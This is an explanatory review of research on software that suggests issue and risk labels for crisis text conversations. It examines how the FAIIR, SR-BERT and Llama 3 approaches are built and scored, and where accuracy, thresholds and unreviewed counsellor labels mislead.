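# Reliability and human oversight of AI-suggested labels in crisis support services

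## How crisis services label conversations, and what the labels decide

A crisis service connects people in distress with a trained counsellor by phone, text message or online chat, usually for free and often at any hour. Some counsellors are paid staff and many are volunteers. The service records what each conversation was about and how urgent it was, largely with labels from a fixed list. Staff can count these labels across hundreds of thousands of conversations, which are too many to reread. For a little over a decade, researchers have built software that reads a conversation and suggests labels, which a person can then accept, change or reject. It is unknown how widely crisis services have adopted this software. In *Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector*, Crawford, Earle and colleagues (2026) list suicide risk assessment and issue identification among the uses some services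 are exploring, and they expect results from their review of the research by winter 2027.

The labels are easy to confuse because each kind can involve suicide. An issue label names a topic of the conversation, such as grief, bullying or suicide, and one conversation can have several. A risk label records how much danger the service user (the person who contacts the service) is in, up to imminent risk of suicide. Software adds a priority flag to someone's first messages to order the waiting queue.

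### One text conversation, from first message to closing survey

Kids Help Phone, a Canadian non-profit for young people, has run a text service since 2018. In its *Text support Q&A with a Black crisis responder*, a volunteer says that an automatic reply welcomes people who text in, asks what is on their mind, and explains that the conversation is confidential unless someone is in immediate danger or discloses abuse.

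The first label comes while the service user is still in the queue, when software compares their opening words with a word list and sets a priority flag. Obadinma, Lachana and colleagues (2024) report in *FAIIR* that the algorithm belongs to Crisis Text Line, a text service in the United States that has partnered with Kids Help Phone. A medium flag stands for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A high flag stands for imminent risk, defined as suicidal thoughts with a plan, access to means and a timeline of no more than 48 hours. Few people are likely to set out all of that in an opening text, so a high flag is better treated as a guess until a person has checked it. The flags also separate people less finely than their names suggest, since about 87% of Kids Help Phone's conversations had a medium flag, 13% a high one and almost none a low one. Obadinma and colleagues sometimes call these flags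 "risk levels", but the percentages show how software classified a few words, without any counsellor's judgement.

Counsellors make that judgement during the conversation. In *Mixed-Initiative Real-Time Topic Modeling & Visualization for Crisis Counseling*, Dinakar, Chen and colleagues (2015) observed counsellors using Crisis Text Line's platform. Each counsellor had to assess whether the service user was a danger to themselves or others, identify the main issues and the person's emotional state, and help them plan the next steps, while handling at least one other conversation and monitoring the queue. An earlier paper from the same project, *Real-time Topic Models for Crisis Counseling* (Dinakar, Chaney and colleagues, 2014), adds that counsellors sorted people into high, medium and low risk, often in several stages, because some service users open up much later than others. This kind of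 risk label can therefore change from one message to the next, and it can take precedence over the flag from the queue.

Services use their assessment of risk to make their most serious decision, whether to send emergency help. At Kids Help Phone, paid supervisors monitor the texting platform in real time and can step in. They have graduate degrees in fields such as social work or long experience of crisis work, according to Kids Help Phone's *Our trained, volunteer crisis responders*. The volunteer cannot identify a service user from the phone number, but a supervisor can look up identifying information when someone's safety requires it. The supervisor may then have to call child protection, an ambulance or the police, according to Kids Help Phone's *Texting FAQs*. The volunteer tries to keep the conversation going until the emergency services take over. During the pilot of the text service,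 supervisors carried out one or two such interventions a day. Disclosures of abuse are handled in a similar way, because counsellors have a duty to report them. In both cases, people act on what the service user has written and how the counsellor and supervisor read it, before anyone has recorded an issue label.

After the conversation ends, the counsellor fills in a survey and picks at least one of 19 issue labels. Counsellors choose at their own discretion, guided by their training, and normally nobody reviews the choice. Service users receive a separate, optional survey about themselves and how helpful the conversation was, and about 17% complete it.

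### What the issue labels contain and what they feed

Fourteen of Kids Help Phone's 19 labels name a problem: anxiety or stress, depression, isolation, grief, relationships, bullying, suicide, self-harm, substance abuse, eating and body image, gender or sexual identity, and emotional, physical and sexual abuse. The other five mostly describe the contact: a person seeking help for someone else, a person who never replied to the greeting, a prank, a test of the system, and "other". Obadinma and colleagues analysed 703,975 conversations from 2018 to early 2023. The anxiety or stress label appeared more than 244,000 times and the prank label about 2,800 times. Slightly over half of the conversations had one label, and nearly all the rest had two to nine.

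The label definitions overlap. Emotional abuse includes bullying and intimidation, although bullying has its own label, and isolation could fit a large share of all conversations. Two careful counsellors could therefore label the same transcript differently without either making a mistake. The suicide label is also very broad, covering everything from suicidal thoughts to an attempt. It is useful for counting how often suicide comes up, but it cannot replace a risk label because it groups people with passing thoughts with people in immediate danger.

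Kids Help Phone uses the labels in aggregate to follow trends in what young people contact it about, support its counsellors, and report to funders and other agencies. *Keyphrase Generative Representation of Youth Crisis Conversations Beyond Static Taxonomies* (Badawi, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) lists further uses of such records across crisis services: supervision, quality assurance, decisions about resources, and audits of triage (the sorting of contacts by urgency). None of these has to happen within minutes, but errors can still do harm, because a problem that counsellors rarely record will look rare in the reports that guide spending. A fixed list also omits some topics that funders ask about or reports need to cover, such as climate anxiety, so Kids Help Phone staff regularly search the archive for them. For the 2026 study, experienced counsellors and supervisors helped expand the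 list from 19 labels to 39.

Other services use different categories. In *SAGE*, Aharon, Ben Dayan and colleagues (2026) worked with Hebrew-language chats from a national non-profit. At the end of a session, its volunteers choose from 29 categories of distress and rate, from 1 to 5, how much relief the session seemed to bring. When lists differ this much, label counts from two services are hard to compare, and a model trained on one list cannot be used with the other without changes.

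### Why services want suggestions

One reason is volume. Kids Help Phone's text service had handled over a million interactions by the time Obadinma and colleagues wrote, and demand rose by 51% in 2020, during the pandemic. *Transforming Youth Mental Health Support* (2025), a post by the Vector Institute, the Canadian research institute that helped build Kids Help Phone's labelling model, reports that the organisation has counted more than 22 million interactions across all its services since the start of 2020.

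Paperwork takes time away from people who are waiting. In the sessions that Dinakar and colleagues describe in their 2015 paper, note-taking alone took up 38% of counsellors' time. This is a rough figure, based on observing two counsellors for two hours each on three days. Counsellors also had to write a closing report. All the counsellors interviewed found it time-consuming and too simple for the problems people brought. When a service user came back, none of them read the earlier reports; they used the notes and the transcript instead. For those counsellors, at least, the report was work done for the organisation, which helps explain why it might get little care at the end of a hard conversation.

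The records are also uneven. Counsellors set Kids Help Phone's original labels during routine work, usually with no second person checking them. Obadinma and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the labels. They built FAIIR, a model that suggests labels from the list of 19, partly to identify issues more accurately and partly to reduce counsellors' workload.

In 2014 and 2015, before today's language models, a group led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed Fathom, a prototype for Crisis Text Line that its makers believed to be the first software to assist crisis counsellors in real time. It used a topic model, a statistical method that treats each conversation as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. Psychologists checked whether the topics made sense, and the researchers used the approved topics to annotate 8,106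 archived conversations and train a second model. During a live conversation, Fathom added the probability of each word the service user sent to the totals for the topics associated with that word. It charted these totals and updated them with each message. The counsellor could set how strong a topic had to be before it appeared, and could click on a point in a chart to see the message behind it.

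Seven people with crisis-counselling training compared Fathom with the same interface minus the charts. Six preferred Fathom for finding the issues and emotional state in a conversation handed over by a colleague, and all seven preferred it for summarising a returning service user's history. For assessing risk, five preferred to read the transcript. They said that risk depends on more than the topics raised, and that the tone and intensity of someone's answers to direct questions matter a great deal. Three also wanted topics such as suicidal thoughts to stay prominent however small their share of the conversation, because in a chart of proportions one short message about suicide can almost vanish in a long exchange about family. The study was too small to settle which display is better, and it used prepared conversations and a researcher playing the service user. The participants' reason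 for reading the transcript is harder to dismiss, because a list of topics leaves out how a person answers.

### When a suggestion arrives

Fathom displayed its topics while the counsellor could still act on them. FAIIR, as Obadinma and colleagues tested it, labels whole conversations after they end. A label suggested then comes too late to affect how long the service user waited, how the counsellor assessed the danger, or whether the supervisor called an ambulance. It can still correct the record, or lead a supervisor to review the conversation and perhaps arrange a follow-up.

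The literature does not always distinguish labels applied after a conversation from labels available before or during it. Obadinma and colleagues conclude that help with identifying issues makes emergency interventions and mandatory reporting possible in critical situations. However, a label on a finished transcript comes too late for the emergency in that transcript. To have the effect they describe, the model would have to run on the queue or on a conversation in progress, and they treat real-time use, triage and better flagging of people at risk as future work. In May 2025, the Vector Institute's post still listed the move into frontline workflows as a future step.

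Timing also affects what a test can show. A model scored on complete transcripts can use everything the service user said, including disclosures in the last few minutes, while a model assessing people still in the queue has only an opening message. Aharon and colleagues dealt with a version of this problem in their system, which recommends replies during a chat. They used the counsellors' end-of-session labels in training but hid them when the system made predictions, because in real use those labels would not exist yet.

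### How researchers score a suggestion

Most published results rely on a few measures, which can be defined with an invented example. Suppose 10 of 100 archived conversations have suicide as a reference label, the label researchers score the model against. This may be the counsellor's original label or one an expert added later. The model gives each conversation a confidence score between 0 and 1, and suggests the label if the score is above a threshold.

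| Threshold | Labels suggested | Matching the reference | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 18 | 9 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

Precision is the share of suggested labels that match the reference, which is 6 out of 8 at the higher threshold. Recall is the share of reference labels that the model suggested, which is 6 out of 10 at that threshold. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it drops sharply if either is low. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 finds three more of the ten conversations but also adds seven more false suggestions, so F1 barely changes.

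The better row depends on where the service uses the label. On a closing form, a counsellor can reject a false suggestion in a moment. In a queue, nine false flags could put nine people ahead of others who need help sooner, while one missed case could leave someone in danger waiting.

AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random conversation with the label than to a random one without it. The example contains 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. If the model ranks 855 of them correctly, the AUC is 0.95, whereas guessing would give 0.5. That figure applies to both rows of the table, including the one in which half the suggestions are wrong. Accuracy can make a model look even better than it is. Software that never suggested the label would be right about 90 of the 100 conversations but would miss all 10 that have it. Obadinma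 and colleagues make the same point about their data, where most of the 19 labels are absent from any given conversation.

When a conversation can have several labels, researchers can score each label across all conversations, as in the table, or score each conversation across all its labels and then average those scores. If a conversation's reference labels are grief and isolation and the model suggests grief, anxiety and depression, its precision for that conversation is one third and its recall is one half. Obadinma and colleagues report both kinds of score. The average over conversations can be fairly high even when the model does much worse on a rare label, such as physical abuse.

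All of these measures except AUC change with the threshold, and all of them depend on the reference labels. If a tired counsellor left out the grief label and the model suggested it, the suggestion counts as an error.

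## How the suggestion models are built

Researchers train a model on the original labels and then score it against them, so a label that a tired counsellor forgot can distort both the model and its score. FAIIR is a good example because Obadinma and colleagues describe each stage of its construction, from the raw transcripts to the list of suggestions.

### Preparing the transcripts

FAIIR was built from 703,975 archived conversations involving 340,512 service users and 7,937 counsellors. Software first replaced identifying details, such as names and places, with a placeholder. It often removed too much, including whole sentences and harmless words such as "turkey", which it may have classified as the country.

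*DeepHelp* (Cahn, 2021), on the British crisis text service Shout, reports that removing too much text makes models less effective, but accepts this as a necessary sacrifice for privacy. The harm to a labelling model depends on which words are removed. If the only mention of a death is removed but the grief label stays, the model trains on an example whose text no longer supports its label.

The software then splits each transcript into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The median conversation had 850 tokens. FAIIR accepts up to 2,000 tokens, enough to process 94.4% of conversations in full.

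### Choosing a language model

Obadinma and colleagues compared four existing language models on a random sample of 50,000 conversations. All four were transformers, a type of neural network that represents each token as a list of numbers and repeatedly adjusts those numbers based on the surrounding tokens, so the word "down" gets different numbers in "feeling down" and "sit down". Each model had already been trained on large amounts of other text, so the researchers only had to adapt it to the 19 labels.

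Two of the models, Longformer and Conversational BERT, tied with an F1 of 0.56. The other two, DialogLED and MVP, include a text-generating component and scored 0.35 and 0.31. MVP had a recall of 0.82 but a precision of 0.20, which suggests it assigned labels far too freely.

Longformer only tied on performance, although Obadinma and colleagues cite superior performance as a reason for choosing it. Their better reason is that it can process longer texts. BERT models accept at most 512 tokens, so they would miss about 40% of the median conversation. A standard transformer compares every token with every other, so 2,000 tokens need about 15 times as many comparisons as 512. Longformer needs fewer because it compares most tokens only with their neighbours and connects only a few selected tokens to the whole text.

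*Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale* reports that Shout's researchers also chose Longformer, because 82% of their conversations were over 512 words. It also reports that very long conversations at Shout typically involve very high risk. If the same is true at Kids Help Phone, the 5.6% of conversations that FAIIR cuts short include a disproportionate number of people in danger. To handle long conversations at Shout, Cahn instead tried running BERT on separate pieces of a conversation and combining the results.

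### Training in two stages

The first stage used no labels, so it could not pass on counsellors' labelling mistakes. The researchers hid 15% of the tokens in each conversation and trained Longformer to predict them from the rest. Filling the gap in "I failed my ____ and I can't tell my parents" requires learning something about how young people write about school and family. Obadinma and colleagues believe this stage gave FAIIR much of its grasp of context, but they report no version trained without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

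In the second stage, called fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the original labels. The researchers used 422,385 conversations for training and 140,795 for checking progress and choosing settings, and kept another 140,795 for the final test. For each conversation, the model produces 19 scores between 0 and 1, one per label. The scores are independent, so several can be high at once and they need not add up to 1. Training compares each score with what the counsellor recorded, using this penalty:

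penalty = −[y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

Here p is the score, and y is 1 if the counsellor recorded the label and 0 if not. If the counsellor recorded grief, a score of 0.9 for that label gives a penalty of 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.30. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers in small steps to reduce the total penalty across all labels and conversations.

Rare labels contribute little to that total. The archive has about 87 times as many anxiety labels as prank labels, so a model could miss every prank and the total would barely change. To counter this, the researchers oversampled conversations with rare labels, so that they came up more often during training. Oversampling repeats existing examples of rare labels but adds no new ones. It can also push scores for those labels too high, because they are more common in training than in real conversations.

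FAIIR combines three Longformer models with slightly different starting values and training settings, and the researchers oversampled for only two of them. Pooled predictions from several models tend to be steadier than predictions from one, because some of the models' individual errors cancel out. Errors in the original labels do not cancel out this way, because all three models trained on the same labels.

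### From scores to suggestions

Obadinma and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.25 to 0.5 for FAIIR's suggestions and judged that 0.25 gave the best balance of precision and recall, especially for rare labels. Because 0.25 was the lowest value they tried, a lower one might have given a better balance.

Lowering the threshold raises recall but tends to reduce precision, because the labels it adds have lower scores and are usually less likely to be right. For the suicide label, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 raised recall from 0.73 to 0.87 and cut precision from 0.75 to 0.63.

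A threshold also implies a judgement about which mistakes are worse. Assume that a score p is the true probability that a label applies. Suggesting the label will be a mistake with probability 1 − p, and leaving it out will be a mistake with probability p. It makes sense to suggest the label when p × (cost of a miss) is greater than (1 − p) × (cost of a false suggestion). At a threshold t the two sides are equal, which gives:

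cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false suggestion = (1 − t) ÷ t

A threshold of 0.25 therefore gives a missed label three times the weight of a false one. After counsellors reviewed 40 conversations, the researchers replaced the single threshold with separate ones. The last column below shows the formula's result for each.

| Labels | Later threshold | Implied cost of a miss (false suggestion = 1) |
|---|---|---|
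| Anxiety or stress, depression, relationships | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Suicide, isolation | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| The other 14 labels | 0.2 | 4.0 |

The researchers based these thresholds on how common each label was, because FAIIR was suggesting the most common ones too often. Suicide is among the five most common labels, so they raised its threshold. Taken literally, the new thresholds imply that missing a prank label is more serious than missing a suicide label, which Kids Help Phone surely did not intend. The ratios are only rough, since FAIIR's scores are not exact probabilities. Still, a threshold that suits record-keeping could be a poor choice for finding people at risk, and a service that wanted to use FAIIR to find them would have to choose a new suicide threshold.

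### The priority sentence

On the advice of Kids Help Phone's experts, the researchers added a sentence to the start of every transcript giving the conversation's priority as high, medium or low, which they took from the priority flag. FAIIR processes this sentence like any other text, and nothing in it indicates that the level is a guess.

In training, the model can learn that high-priority conversations often have the suicide label. This helps when the priority flag is right. But someone may open with a cautious message, receive a medium flag and disclose much greater danger half an hour later. The transcript still begins with a sentence giving the priority as medium, which may lower the model's score for the suicide label even though the flag understated the danger.

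Some evidence fits this worry. At a threshold of 0.5, FAIIR found 86% of the original suicide labels in conversations with a high flag and 65% in those with a medium flag. The priority sentence may not be the cause of the difference, because people with a high flag mention suicide at the outset and their conversations are probably easier to label anyway. Obadinma and colleagues conclude that performance varies little between the two groups, which is true of the averages over all labels but not of the suicide label. They do not report running the same transcripts with the sentence changed or removed, which would directly test how much it affects the scores.

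Because the sentence gives FAIIR the priority flag as input, FAIIR also cannot give a service an independent second opinion on its flags. If Crisis Text Line changed its flagging algorithm, FAIIR's input would change even if FAIIR stayed the same. A revision that produced many low flags would be a particular problem, since the training data contained almost none.

### What unreviewed labels teach a model

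When a counsellor forgets to record a label, training pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Suppose a conversation is plainly about a bereavement but the counsellor did not record grief. Then y is 0, and the penalty is 2.30 for a confident score of 0.9 but only 0.11 for a score of 0.1.

If counsellors recorded grief in 60 of every 100 conversations like this one, the score with the lowest total penalty across them would be 0.6, however obvious the grief was. FAIIR's scores are therefore best understood as estimates of how likely a Kids Help Phone counsellor is to record a label. For labels that counsellors often leave out, that likelihood will be lower than the chance that the issue came up.

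Obadinma and colleagues note that counsellors may record isolation selectively. If they do, the model will tend to give isolation low scores even where the label clearly fits, which is another reason for a low threshold. FAIIR's recall for isolation rose from 0.40 at a threshold of 0.5 to 0.70 at 0.25, which is at least consistent with this explanation.

One careless person among 7,937 counsellors has little influence on the model. More data also reduces the effect of random labelling errors, which partly cancel out, but it does not correct habits that most counsellors share. If their training leads them to record bullying but not emotional abuse when both apply, FAIIR will learn to do the same, and another million conversations labelled that way would only make it do so more consistently.

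Risk labels have this problem too. Cahn warns that Shout volunteers' assessments of suicide risk may be quite subjective and add significant noise to the training data. The thesis proposes using a model to label more finished conversations automatically, then training a real-time model on the larger set. That would help where labels are scarce, but the real-time model would inherit the labelling model's mistakes.

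A similar loop can form once counsellors receive suggestions. If a counsellor accepts a wrong label without much thought, it looks like any other original label in the archive, and the next version of the model may train on it. Services can reduce this risk by recording which labels a model suggested and what the counsellor did with each one.

### What FAIIR's keywords can explain

A list of scores gives a counsellor no reason for a suggestion. To supply one, the researchers used integrated gradients, a method that divides the credit for a score among the tokens in the text. It starts from a blank version of the input and moves in small steps towards the real one, measuring at each step how sensitive the score is to each token. In simplified form:

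credit for a token = (its real value − its blank value) × average sensitivity along the way

The credits add up to the difference between the scores for the real text and the blank text. If the grief score is 0.8 for a conversation and 0.1 for blank text, the tokens' credits add up to 0.7, and "funeral" might account for 0.3 of that. Obadinma and colleagues call the tokens with enough credit "natural keywords".

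These keywords can reveal that a model relies on something irrelevant, such as a greeting, but they cannot show that a label is correct, because wrong suggestions have keywords too. The researchers also lost much of the meaning when they filtered out very common words, conjunctions, prepositions, most verbs, and words such as "might" and "would", which left mainly nouns and adjectives. Lists of very common words usually include "not", so denying an intention could produce the same keywords as stating it.

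Keywords are hard to interpret without reading the conversations they came from. Across 10,000 conversations with the suicide label, "plan" was among the ten most frequent keywords, which the researchers think may mean that many service users have serious plans. But the transcripts also include the counsellors' messages, and counsellors ask about plans when they assess risk and help people plan their next steps. The word "home" is just as unclear. The researchers suggest that it appears in suicide conversations because counsellors were trying to find out where the person was, and in sexual abuse conversations because home may be where the abuse happened. Both explanations could be right, but someone would have to read the conversations to find out. The researchers call for more rigorous assessment of the keywords before anyone relies on them.

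### Adding psychological theory

FAIIR learns only from transcripts, flags and labels. *Predicting suicide risk in real-time crisis hotline chats* (Grimland, Benatov and colleagues, 2024) describes SR-BERT, a model that also uses some knowledge from research on suicide. The researchers worked with Sahar, an online crisis chat service in Israel. SR-BERT does a narrower job than FAIIR, assigning one risk label that shows whether someone in the chat expresses suicidal thoughts. The data consisted of 17,654 chats in Hebrew, of which Sahar's volunteers had marked 3,097 as showing suicide risk.

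The researchers built a lexicon of words and phrases in 20 categories, such as hopelessness and the feeling of not belonging. They started from the main theories of suicide, added wording from standard psychological questionnaires, and then looked for missing expressions in 200 chats that volunteers had marked as suicidal. They tagged each entry as raising or lowering risk.

SR-BERT uses the lexicon during pre-training, when it is trained to predict how strongly a chat features certain lexicon categories. It does not search for the phrases when it later assesses a chat. Using five categories worked better than using all 20. Other pre-training tasks train the model on the content and order of messages. Unlike Longformer, SR-BERT handles long chats by encoding each message separately in one part of the model and processing the sequence of encoded messages in another.

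Adding the lexicon raised recall from 72.9% to 78.3%, while precision stayed at about 69%. The test set probably included around 465 chats with suicide risk, so the model found roughly 25 more of them with the lexicon. AUC was 92.1% with or without it, which means the model did not get better at ranking chats overall.

This design is attractive for a service with thousands of labelled conversations rather than hundreds of thousands, because theory makes up for some of the missing data. But someone has to keep the lexicon up to date, and it will miss slang and unusual ways of describing despair. The researchers also left out factors with fewer than 500 mentions in the chats, so the lexicon might lack a rare but serious warning sign. It is also not fully independent of the volunteers' judgement, since some of its phrases come from chats they had marked as suicidal. When three psychologists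 relabelled 600 chats without seeing the volunteers' decisions, chance-corrected agreement was 0.731, which is good but leaves a fair number of disputed cases. Grimland and colleagues point out that the volunteers took part in the chats live and may sometimes have judged the mood better.

The paper also tries to open the "black box" of the model's predictions, but it overstates what it achieves. Its main analysis relates the lexicon's categories to the volunteers' labels. For example, hopelessness went with roughly double the odds of a suicide-risk label. This is useful information about the chats, but it does not show how SR-BERT reaches a prediction, which integrated gradients are at least designed to do. The results would also be easy to misuse. Mentions of bullying went with slightly lower odds of suicide risk, perhaps because these people had contacted Sahar for help with the bullying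 itself. Everyone in the comparison was already in distress, so this finding is no reason to worry less about someone who reports being bullied.

### Using a general model without task training

FAIIR can only suggest labels from the list it was trained on. Adding a label requires finding or creating labelled conversations and retraining FAIIR, and Kids Help Phone's archive has original labels only for the old 19. When Badawi and colleagues moved to 39 labels, they avoided this problem by using Llama 3, a general text-generating model that Meta released in 2024. Their version has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 149 million in one Longformer.

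Llama 3 was not trained on labelled crisis conversations. The researchers gave it the transcript, the list of 39 labels, and an instruction to assign every label that the conversation supported. The list has four main groups: health and wellbeing, safety and violence, identity and relationships, and other. It includes subjects such as racism, ableism and online exploitation, which the shorter old list did not separate out. Staff can change the list by editing the instruction. The model does not copy the habits behind Kids Help Phone's original labels, but it does have whatever biases it acquired from its general training data.

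In a second approach, Llama 3 writes up to five keyphrases for each conversation instead of choosing from a list. Its instructions are to keep the phrases brief, avoid diagnosis and use language similar to that of young people. Some keyphrases covered topics that even the 39 labels lack, including forced marriage, immigration problems and the burden of caring for a relative.

Keyphrases are harder to count than labels because similar problems may produce different phrases, such as "money worries" and "can't afford rent". To compare keyphrases with the old labels, the researchers looked for matching words or measured how similar each phrase was to each label. One similarity rule had an F1 of 0.20, below the 0.23 from assigning labels at random, while the best rules reached 0.49. A service that turned keyphrases back into labels for its reports would therefore need to test the matching rule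 as carefully as the model.

The limit of five phrases could also exclude a brief mention of suicide, the same concern counsellors had about Fathom's charts. A similarity score measures how alike two phrases are, not how likely the service user is to be suicidal, so it gives staff no sound basis for setting a cautious threshold.

Badawi and colleagues name further risks of text-generating models, including invented content, uneven detail and reduced transparency. Their search tool addresses part of this problem. Staff enter a topic, the software finds conversations with similar keyphrases, and Llama 3 is prompted to supply word-for-word excerpts as evidence. Anyone with access to the transcript can check whether an excerpt is real. But the prompt is for passages that support the match, so a reader who relies on the excerpts alone may miss passages that contradict it.

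Privacy also influenced the choice of model. Kids Help Phone can run Llama 3 on its own computers, so transcripts do not have to go to an outside company. Compressed versions of the model are fast enough to use during a conversation. So far the researchers have tested the method only on past conversations, and they recommend a trial on new ones before anyone judges its safety.

Developers are also adding text-generating models to software that many helplines share. Tech Matters' *Designing Trustworthy AI for Helplines for Automated Data Entry* describes two features for Aselo, the organisation's open-source contact-centre platform. One drafts a summary of the conversation, and the other helps choose issue categories. Tech Matters wants to save counsellors time while preserving their control, but it also presents the two features as the foundation for a "fully automated" data-entry assistant.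 Full automation would preserve that control only if counsellors could still see and correct what the assistant enters.

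## Tests on archived conversations

Obadinma and colleagues tested how well FAIIR reproduces counsellors' labels, using 140,795 archived conversations kept out of training. Their February 2025 preprint reports an average AUC of 0.94 across the 19 labels. With the threshold at 0.25, precision averaged 0.58 per conversation, recall 0.81 and F1 0.64. FAIIR therefore suggested most of the labels counsellors had recorded, but also many they had not. It reproduced the counsellor's exact set of labels in a quarter of the conversations, or in about a third with the threshold at 0.5.

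The 2026 follow-up by Badawi and colleagues reports a higher F1 for FAIIR, 0.71. The accompanying precision (0.67) and recall (0.82) match those in one of the preprint's comparisons with expert labels on 40 conversations. The 0.71 therefore appears to come from that small comparison and does not mean that FAIIR's performance on the archived conversations improved.

### Results for individual labels

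The averages hide large differences between labels. These are FAIIR's results for eight of the 19 labels at the 0.25 threshold:

| Label | AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Self-harm | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Sexual abuse | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Isolation | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Physical abuse | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
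| Emotional abuse | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Bullying | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Other | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Physical abuse has one of the highest AUCs in the table, yet two out of three suggestions for it did not match the counsellors' labels, because the label is so rare. Counsellors had recorded physical abuse in 1,673 of the test conversations, or 1.2%. With a recall of 0.79, FAIIR found about 1,320 of these and missed about 350. With a precision of 0.33, it suggested the label about 4,000 times, so about 2,700 suggestions did not match. The AUC can still be so high because those 2,700 are only 2% of the conversations without the label.

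This may be tolerable for record-keeping, since a counsellor would see a physical abuse suggestion in about 3% of conversations and could reject it quickly. The 350 missed labels are harder to deal with, because nothing on the screen would prompt anyone to look for them.

Obadinma and colleagues attribute the weaker results to labels that are rare or vague. They do not list bullying among the difficult labels, although its F1 of 0.43 is the second lowest of the 19. Bullying is hardly vague, but it overlaps with emotional abuse, so counsellors may record only one of the two.

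In the test, F1 was higher at a threshold of 0.5 than at 0.25 for 14 of the 19 labels, including prank, bullying and all three kinds of abuse. For physical abuse it rose from 0.47 to 0.56. Oversampling may have caused this by inflating the scores of rare labels. The result also casts doubt on one of Obadinma and colleagues' reasons for choosing 0.25, which was that it struck the best balance for rare labels in particular. The average over conversations is still better at 0.25 because common labels such as anxiety and relationships dominate it. A service could reasonably keep the lower threshold for physical abuse, because it finds 79% of the recorded cases, compared with 63% at 0.5.

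### What a model scores for suggesting nothing

Obadinma and colleagues open their discussion of the results with FAIIR's accuracy of 94%, despite their warning about accuracy. This figure counts 19 decisions per conversation, one for each label, and most are easy because most labels do not apply.

A short calculation shows how easy. In the 84,832 later conversations that the researchers used for a silent trial, counsellors recorded 143,442 labels, or about 1.69 per conversation. A model that never suggested anything would get those 1.69 decisions wrong and the rest right:

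accuracy of an empty answer = (19 − 1.69) ÷ 19 = 91.1%

The archive cannot be very different, because about 54% of its conversations had one label and 46% had at least two. That is an average of at least 1.46 labels, so assigning no labels would score at most 92%. Compared with the 91.1%, FAIIR's 94% reduces wrong decisions per conversation from about 1.7 to 1.1. This is a real improvement, with about a third fewer errors, but a much smaller one than "94% accurate" suggests.

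Accuracy can be misleading, as it was for two of the models that the researchers rejected. DialogLED and MVP had similarly low F1 scores, but DialogLED's accuracy was 92% and MVP's was 35%. Judged by accuracy alone, DialogLED would seem far better, even though it left most of the form blank and found only 32% of the recorded labels.

The 94% may not apply at the threshold the researchers chose. They report an accuracy of about 90% at 0.25 for people who completed the demographic survey. That is slightly below the empty answer's 91.1%, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because survey respondents may have had more labels per conversation.

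Accuracy becomes less informative as the list of labels grows, because it also counts labels correctly left out. Badawi and colleagues tested Llama 3 with 39 labels on 129 conversations and presented its accuracy of 0.96 as evidence that the longer list was reliable. Three experts had each ranked up to five labels per conversation, but this test used a label as a reference only if all three had put it in their top two. No conversation could therefore have more than two reference labels, and a model that suggested no labels would be right about at least 37 of the 39 (0.949). If the experts agreed on an average of one label per conversation, that model would score 0.974, which is higher than Llama 3's accuracy.

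Recall and AUC say more about what Llama 3 did:

| Labels counted as correct | Most labels possible | Minimum accuracy of an empty answer | Llama 3: accuracy | Llama 3: recall | Llama 3: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In all three experts' top two | 2 | 94.9% | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| In at least two experts' top two | 3 | 92.3% | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Chosen by any expert | 15 | 61.5% | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

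Llama 3 found two-thirds of the labels that every expert considered central, but fewer than half when the count included labels that only some experts had chosen. This is respectable for a fairly small model with no training on labelled crisis conversations, but it would not be enough for a service that relied on the model to notice every serious issue.

Recall has a similar weakness in the same paper's test of topic searches. Badawi and colleagues compared their keyphrase search with a data analyst's keyword search. On bullying, 14 of 20 keyphrase matches were right, against 5 of 20 for the analyst. On body image, 11 of 15 were right, against 8 of 15. This is encouraging for staff who gather examples for reports. But the paper also reports 100% recall for both methods, and accuracy is identical to precision in every case. Both results would occur if the researchers scored only conversations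 that the searches returned. In that case, the test could not detect relevant conversations that a search missed, so the 100% recall would not show that either search had found them all.

*Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale* should be read with the same caution. Shout's researchers trained a model to recognise six behaviours in single messages, such as expressing distress or asking questions, and report a score of 95%, which is again the share of yes-or-no decisions that were right. If each message showed one behaviour, a model that detected none would still score 83%. The researchers also predicted the stage of the conversation (88%) and a few demographic characteristics (96%), but they did not test issue or risk labels, so the study gives no direct evidence about either.

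### Suicide labels after a less alarming start

With the threshold at 0.25, FAIIR found 93% of the original suicide labels in conversations with a high priority flag and 84% in those with a medium flag. It was therefore more than twice as likely to miss the label in the medium-flag conversations, where the opening messages had raised less alarm.

Most of the missed labels were in the medium group. If w is the share of suicide-labelled conversations that had a high flag, the overall recall of 0.87 has to satisfy:

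0.87 = w × 0.93 + (1 − w) × 0.84

This gives a w of about one third. Out of every 100 suicide-labelled conversations, FAIIR would miss the label in about 2 that had a high flag and 11 that had a medium flag. Roughly four out of five missed labels came after a medium flag, though rounding in the published figures makes these numbers approximate.

FAIIR ranked conversations in the medium group at least as well as those in the high group, with AUCs for the suicide label of 0.94 and 0.92. A likelier explanation for the missed labels is that scores are lower after a medium flag, so more of the conversations that should have the label fall below the threshold. A lower threshold for the medium group would recover some of them but add false suggestions, and precision in that group was already only 0.55, compared with 0.80 in the high group.

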